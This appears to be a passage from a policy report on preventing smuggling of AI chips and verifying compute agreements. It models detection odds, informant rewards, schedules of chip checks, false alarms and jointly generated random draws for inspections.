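Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and news reports of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. That is about 45% of its median estimate of the total, and about 19% of its highest estimate. If these percentages were the odds of punishment, even 19% would exceed several of the thresholds in the table.

The real odds are almost certainly lower. Reporters can show that chips reached China without identifying anyone a court can convict. Large schemes are also easier to notice, so the share of schemes discovered is probably smaller than the share of smuggled chips discovered. Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalism had together revealed just over ten schemes. CNAS says that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

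If one documented chip in five eventually leads to a penalty, the chance of punishment is about 9%. With the full civil penalty, that is enough to deter the smuggler who expects $12 million, but not the ones who expect $30 million or $60 million. The one-in-five figure is a guess, though the amount of smuggling suggests that many people in the trade consider the risk worth taking.

Raising the chance of punishment from 9% to 25% would take an additional, independent check with an 18% chance of leading to punishment. BIS could achieve this by visiting a random 18% of foreign buyers, if every visit to a buyer that had diverted chips led to punishment. With 1,000 buyers, that would mean about 180 visits during the period in which a diversion could still be found. If only half the visits to buyers that had diverted chips led to punishment, BIS would need about 360 visits.

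The agency may struggle to do even this. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which has to cover its work on many other goods as well as chips. Avellar and Grunewald think the money would not fully close the gap in resources, and recommend methods that let companies and auditors do much of the work.

Comparing trade records can help BIS choose whom to visit, and a smuggler can't defeat the comparison by staging a room of dummy servers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain some of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips in a similar way through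 universities, Southeast Asian middlemen and the owners of a $4.6 billion importer.

### Rewards for informants

A smuggling scheme needs people to order the replicas, change the labels, arrange the freight and explain the payments to a bank. These people know things that a location ping or an inspector might miss, so a government can raise the chance of detection by paying one of them to come forward.

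The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up a similar programme for export controls. At the same percentages, an informant would receive $24 million to $72 million from a collected penalty of $240 million, which could easily be more than an employee's share of the smuggling profits.

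Suppose ten people know about a scheme, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If every report leads to the full penalty, combining this with a 9% chance of punishment from other sources gives a 26% chance of punishment, just above the threshold for the $60 million profit. If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the combined chance would be about 46%, without any extra inspections of sites where nothing was wrong.

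Informants also protect against failures that affect every ping. If a smuggler has had the chips' keys extracted, even a million pings may detect nothing, but the engineer who extracted the keys could still report it.

Smugglers would adapt by telling fewer people and dividing the work so that each person knows less, which would at least make large schemes harder to run. Rewards would work less well inside a state-run operation, where an informant might face prison or worse and would have trouble collecting the money. Rewards would also fail against front companies with no assets if they were paid only out of the fines collected. BIS would therefore need a fund that pays for useful information even when it can't collect a fine.

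Large rewards would attract false accusations, some from competitors. As an inexpensive first test, BIS can ask the owner to return a few randomly chosen chips. If an informant says that half the chips at a site are missing, for example, BIS can demand five, and an honest owner should be able to produce all five within two days.

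## A worked schedule for a data centre of 100,000 chips

Remote reports, workload tests, power meters and inspections each cover part of the problem, so a verifier has to decide how much of each to use. The schedule here is an illustration, with numbers invented for this report. It assumes that the owner of a data centre with 100,000 registered chips secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden 30-day training run. If the chips are H100s, the run would reach about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

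### From expected hits to checks per day

For each check, the verifier picks one of the 100,000 chips at random and tests what it is computing, for example by taking a snapshot of its memory. The checks follow a memoryless schedule, and the owner has no time to hide forbidden work once a check begins. We assume for now that the test always detects such work.

Each check has a 5% chance of landing on a chip in the run. If the verifier makes r checks a day, the expected number of hits over 30 days is

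λ = r × 0.05 × 30 = 1.5r.

If λ is the expected number of hits, the chance of no hits is e^(−λ), and the detection probability is 1 − e^(−λ). One expected hit leaves a 37% chance of none. A 99% detection probability requires ln(100), or about 4.6, expected hits, which means 3.1 checks a day across the data centre. At that rate, the verifier would check any particular chip about once every 89 years.

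A general version, simpler than Shavit's formula because it ignores stored snapshots, is

r = N × ln(1/(1 − p)) / (k × s × T),

where N is the number of chips, p the detection probability, k the number of chips in the run, s the chance that the test recognises the work on one of those chips, and T the length of the run in days. The per-check sensitivity is s × k/N.

| Forbidden run | Chance that the test recognises it | Checks a day for 99% detection |
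|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips, 30 days | 100% | 3.1 |
| 5,000 chips, 30 days | 10% | 31 |
| 5,000 chips, 2 days | 100% | 46 |
| 50 chips, 30 days | 100% | 307 |
| 50 chips, 2 days | 10% | 46,000 |

The owner can't lower the chance of being caught by trading chips for days, because that chance depends only on the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. Using 75,000 chips for two days takes as much computing as using 5,000 for 30 days, and the same 3.1 checks a day would catch either run equally often. The shorter and smaller runs in the table are harder to catch because they do less computing.

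But a fast run leaves the verifier less time to react. The first hit comes after 6.5 days on average in the 30-day run, and after about ten hours in the two-day run on 75,000 chips.

### The rate that deters

Deterrence usually takes far fewer checks than 99% detection. The table below gives the number of checks in 30 days that just meets the deterrence threshold for the original run, again assuming a perfect test. The threshold is G/(G + F) if a cheat who is caught loses the gain, and G/F if they keep it.

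| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Checks in 30 days if detection forfeits the gain | Checks in 30 days if the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 13.9 | no number is enough |
| 1/9 | 46 | no number is enough |

By comparison, a 99% chance of detection takes 92 checks. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use the first of these thresholds for audits of private data. They calculate that a 5% chance of detection deters only if the penalty is at least 19 times the gain, and a 10% chance only if it is at least nine times the gain, as in the top two rows.

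A verifier should rely on those two rows only if it is confident that someone will impose the penalty. It also has to decide how late in the run a detection still counts. Requiring detection by day 15 doubles every number in the table. Using a test that recognises forbidden work only 10% of the time multiplies them by ten. Even with that test, if the penalty is three times the gain, the verifier needs only two or three checks a day over the full 30 days.

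### Where frequency stops helping

All these figures assume that checks fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the owner has found a way to defeat every check of this kind, such as a stolen key that makes false snapshots look genuine. The detection probability is then

(1 − q) × (1 − e^(−λ)),

which can't exceed 1 − q however often the verifier checks. The next table takes q as 20%. The last column adds a different kind of check, which has a 50% chance of catching the run and does not share the weakness.

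| Checks a day | No shared failure | 20% chance of shared failure | With a second kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% | 90% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |

Increasing the number of checks from three a day to 300 adds one percentage point. Using the second kind of check adds 11 points, although it misses half of all runs. A verifier does slightly better with one check a day plus the second kind than with 300 a day without it.

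Nobody knows the value of q, but it is probably not small for checks built into chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for securing a chip's start-up. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

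The 20% also describes the verifier's uncertainty rather than the owner's. An owner that has tested its method on a copy of the system may be almost sure the method works, and then the checks don't deter it. A shared failure is therefore more dangerous than a 20% chance of missing each violation at random, which an owner couldn't exploit.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that could back each other up. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until research improves them, which is a reason to start with several layers.

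### The easiest route for a cheat

Extra layers help only if they cover the route that a cheat would take. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, each of which is a claim to check:

- the chips really did the work that the owner declared;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- known data centres are doing no undeclared work;
- there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

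A cheat has to defeat only one of these, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. If the detection probabilities are 99%, 95%, 80% and 20%, the system's detection probability is about 20%, and raising the 99% to 99.9% does not change that. By contrast, if a hidden data centre must evade two independent layers that each have a 50% chance of exposing it, the combined chance of exposure is 75%.

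Baker and colleagues note two exceptions. A cheat might split a violation into smaller ones, for example by combining hidden chips with undeclared work at a known site. It might also accept a higher risk to avoid an expensive route. At $30,000 each, 5,000 unregistered chips would cost $150 million, so a cheat expecting to gain $100 million from a single run would not buy them. The verifier should therefore subtract each route's extra cost from the gain when setting that route's threshold, then compare the threshold with the route's detection probability.

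For small runs, hidden chips are likely to be the weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that as dangerous models come to need less computing, controlling known facilities remains manageable but finding hidden capacity becomes intractable. A verifier can monitor each known chip individually, however small the run, but those checks would miss 50 unregistered chips, which would fit in a few racks in an ordinary building.

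### The work that false alarms create

If every chip sent a report each hour, the verifier would receive 2.4 million a day. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 240 false alarms a day.

American ports provide a measured example of how much staff time such alarms take. Their radiation detectors used to go off for harmless cargo such as granite and tile, and an officer had to resolve each alarm. According to Marine Link's *US Ports See Improved Radiation Detecting* (2016), new settings prevented more than 230,000 alarms a year and saved over 57,000 hours of work, or about 15 minutes per alarm. At that rate, 240 alarms a day would take 60 hours of work, or about 12 full-time staff.

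Chip faults can take much longer to explain. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. Numerical errors and silently corrupted data interrupted the job 37 times. Engineers traced the problem to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

Honest operators also have many outages. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Not every failure would stop a chip from reporting, but a verifier that treated each missing report as suspicious would be investigating constantly.

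An owner could also use outages as cover for cheating. Salpekar and colleagues found that with the usual training method, restarting takes about ten of every 18 minutes, so the chips do useful work only 44% of the time. Their improved method raises this to 80%. An owner could use the improved method, claim to be using the old one, and run hidden work in the time saved. That would free up to 36% of the site's capacity, and the forbidden run needs only 5%. This is an inference from the performance figures, and switching between jobs would waste some of the time. Random workload checks would help because they could reveal chips working when the owner said they were restarting.

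The ports reduced false alarms by making their detectors more selective, which cut alarms at seaports by 78%. A chip verifier could automatically request a second report after a failed one. If errors were independent, both reports would fail about once every six weeks across the whole site. A chip with a persistent fault would still fail both times. The verifier would also have to keep the first report as evidence, since someone cheating could hide it before the second.

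Asking each chip for only one report a day, at a random time, would also cut false alarms from 240 a day to ten. One report a day would usually be enough because a chip's identity and firmware seldom change.

### Dividing the work

Suppose the workload test recognises forbidden work 10% of the time and the verifier can run 31 such checks a day. Drawing all 31 at random would give 99% detection if there were no shared failure. But the verifier will also have alarms, outages and tips to follow up, so it could draw ten checks at random and use the other 21 for these.

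Every chip gets at least the ten random checks, which have a 78% chance of catching the 30-day run even if it doesn't look suspicious. Adding a second kind of check that catches half of all runs raises this to 81%, assuming a 20% chance of shared failure (first row of the earlier table). This is enough to deter a risk-neutral owner if the penalty is more than about 1.23 times the gain, even if the owner keeps the gain.

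No group of chips can be exempt from the floor. If the verifier left out 5,000 chips because they only served customers, the owner could use those chips for the forbidden run. A bad record can raise the odds of a check, as in Harrington's scheme, but a good record should not lower them below the floor.

| Kind of check | Frequency | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Automated report | Each chip about once a day, at a random time | Find missing chips and changed firmware |
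| Random workload check | Ten a day, drawn from all chips | Give every forbidden run a real chance of detection |
| Targeted workload check | Up to 21 a day | Follow up alarms, outages and tips |
| Power meter or network tap | Continuous | Catch work that defeats the checks inside the chips |
| Physical inspection | Three or four visits a year, on random dates | Find unregistered chips, tampering and extra cables |

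The number of inspections comes from a similar calculation. Suppose the owner needs 90 days to install a room of unregistered chips, use it and clear it out, and that a visit during that time has an even chance of finding it. If the penalty is three times the gain and the owner keeps the gain, the chance of detection must reach 33% to deter cheating. Random visits every 111 days on average would achieve this. Inspectors can visit only the buildings they are allowed to enter, so the verifier would need sales records, informants and intelligence to find chips elsewhere.

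Avellar and Grunewald suggest dividing the checks in a similar way for exported chips. Timed pings would be the first means of detection, video checks would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit only high-risk sites or those with anomalies. An owner who can fake the pings and the video may never receive a visit. Making some visits at random would close that gap.

Cankaya proposed an escalating investigation for ambiguous findings. Baker and colleagues add two stronger responses, temporarily pausing some of the chips and imposing a partial penalty.

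A verifier could not yet carry out this whole schedule, because the workload tests still need research. Ansari cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers judged that level not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an early agreement would probably need more visits than the table shows.

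### A draw that both sides can trust

The owner may suspect that the verifier keeps choosing the chips that hold its most valuable secrets. Other governments may suspect that the owner has bribed someone to avoid the 5,000 chips in the run. If the two sides generate the random numbers together, neither can control which chips are chosen.

*An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for choosing which companies to inspect. The country and the verifier each pick a secret number and seal it with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number and prevents anyone from changing it. They exchange the sealed numbers, reveal them, add them, and take the remainder after dividing by the length of the list.

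Suppose the verifier picks 73,214 and the owner picks 58,901. The total is 132,115, and the remainder after dividing by 100,000 is 32,115, so the verifier checks chip 32,115. As long as one side picks its number at random, the result is random. Without the seals, whoever announced second could choose a number that selected the chip it wanted. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) applies the same principle to larger groups, where the draw is fair if at least one participant is honest.

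A participant that sees the other numbers first could still refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the result, so the agreement would have to count a refusal as a failed check.

Surprise checks need a further change, because opening both numbers beforehand would tell the owner which chip was next. The verifier could instead publish its sealed number at the start of the day, and the owner would then announce its own. A program would combine the two into that day's list of chips and times, which only the verifier could compute. The next day, the verifier would open its number so that the owner could compare the list with the checks that took place.

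This adaptation of Li and colleagues' method would also expose the skipped checks that worried Achim and Knoepfle, because the opened number would show that a check was due. Using a new number each day limits the damage from a leak. A corrupt official who sold one month-long list could protect the whole forbidden run, but with daily lists the official would have to leak 30 times. For physical inspections, whose dates must stay secret longer, the verifier could open its number at the end of the year.

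Checks on past work don't need a secret draw if the owner commits to its records first, as in AFTUNE. In the system Karamuk and colleagues propose, the owner registers hashes of all its records with several independent servers. A public network produces a new random number every three seconds, and the number that appears two rounds after the commitment determines the sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. Committing to 100,000 records took a laptop a fifth of a second.

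An owner could cheat by registering many slightly different versions of its records and showing only the one with a favourable draw. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are false and the sample covers 10% of them. One honest draw would miss all ten false records 35% of the time, but an owner with five hidden attempts would escape 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having each server accept only one version under a name agreed in advance, such as the site and the date. This works only if at least one of the required servers is honest. An owner that abandons a draw fails the audit, although a server fault can have the same result.
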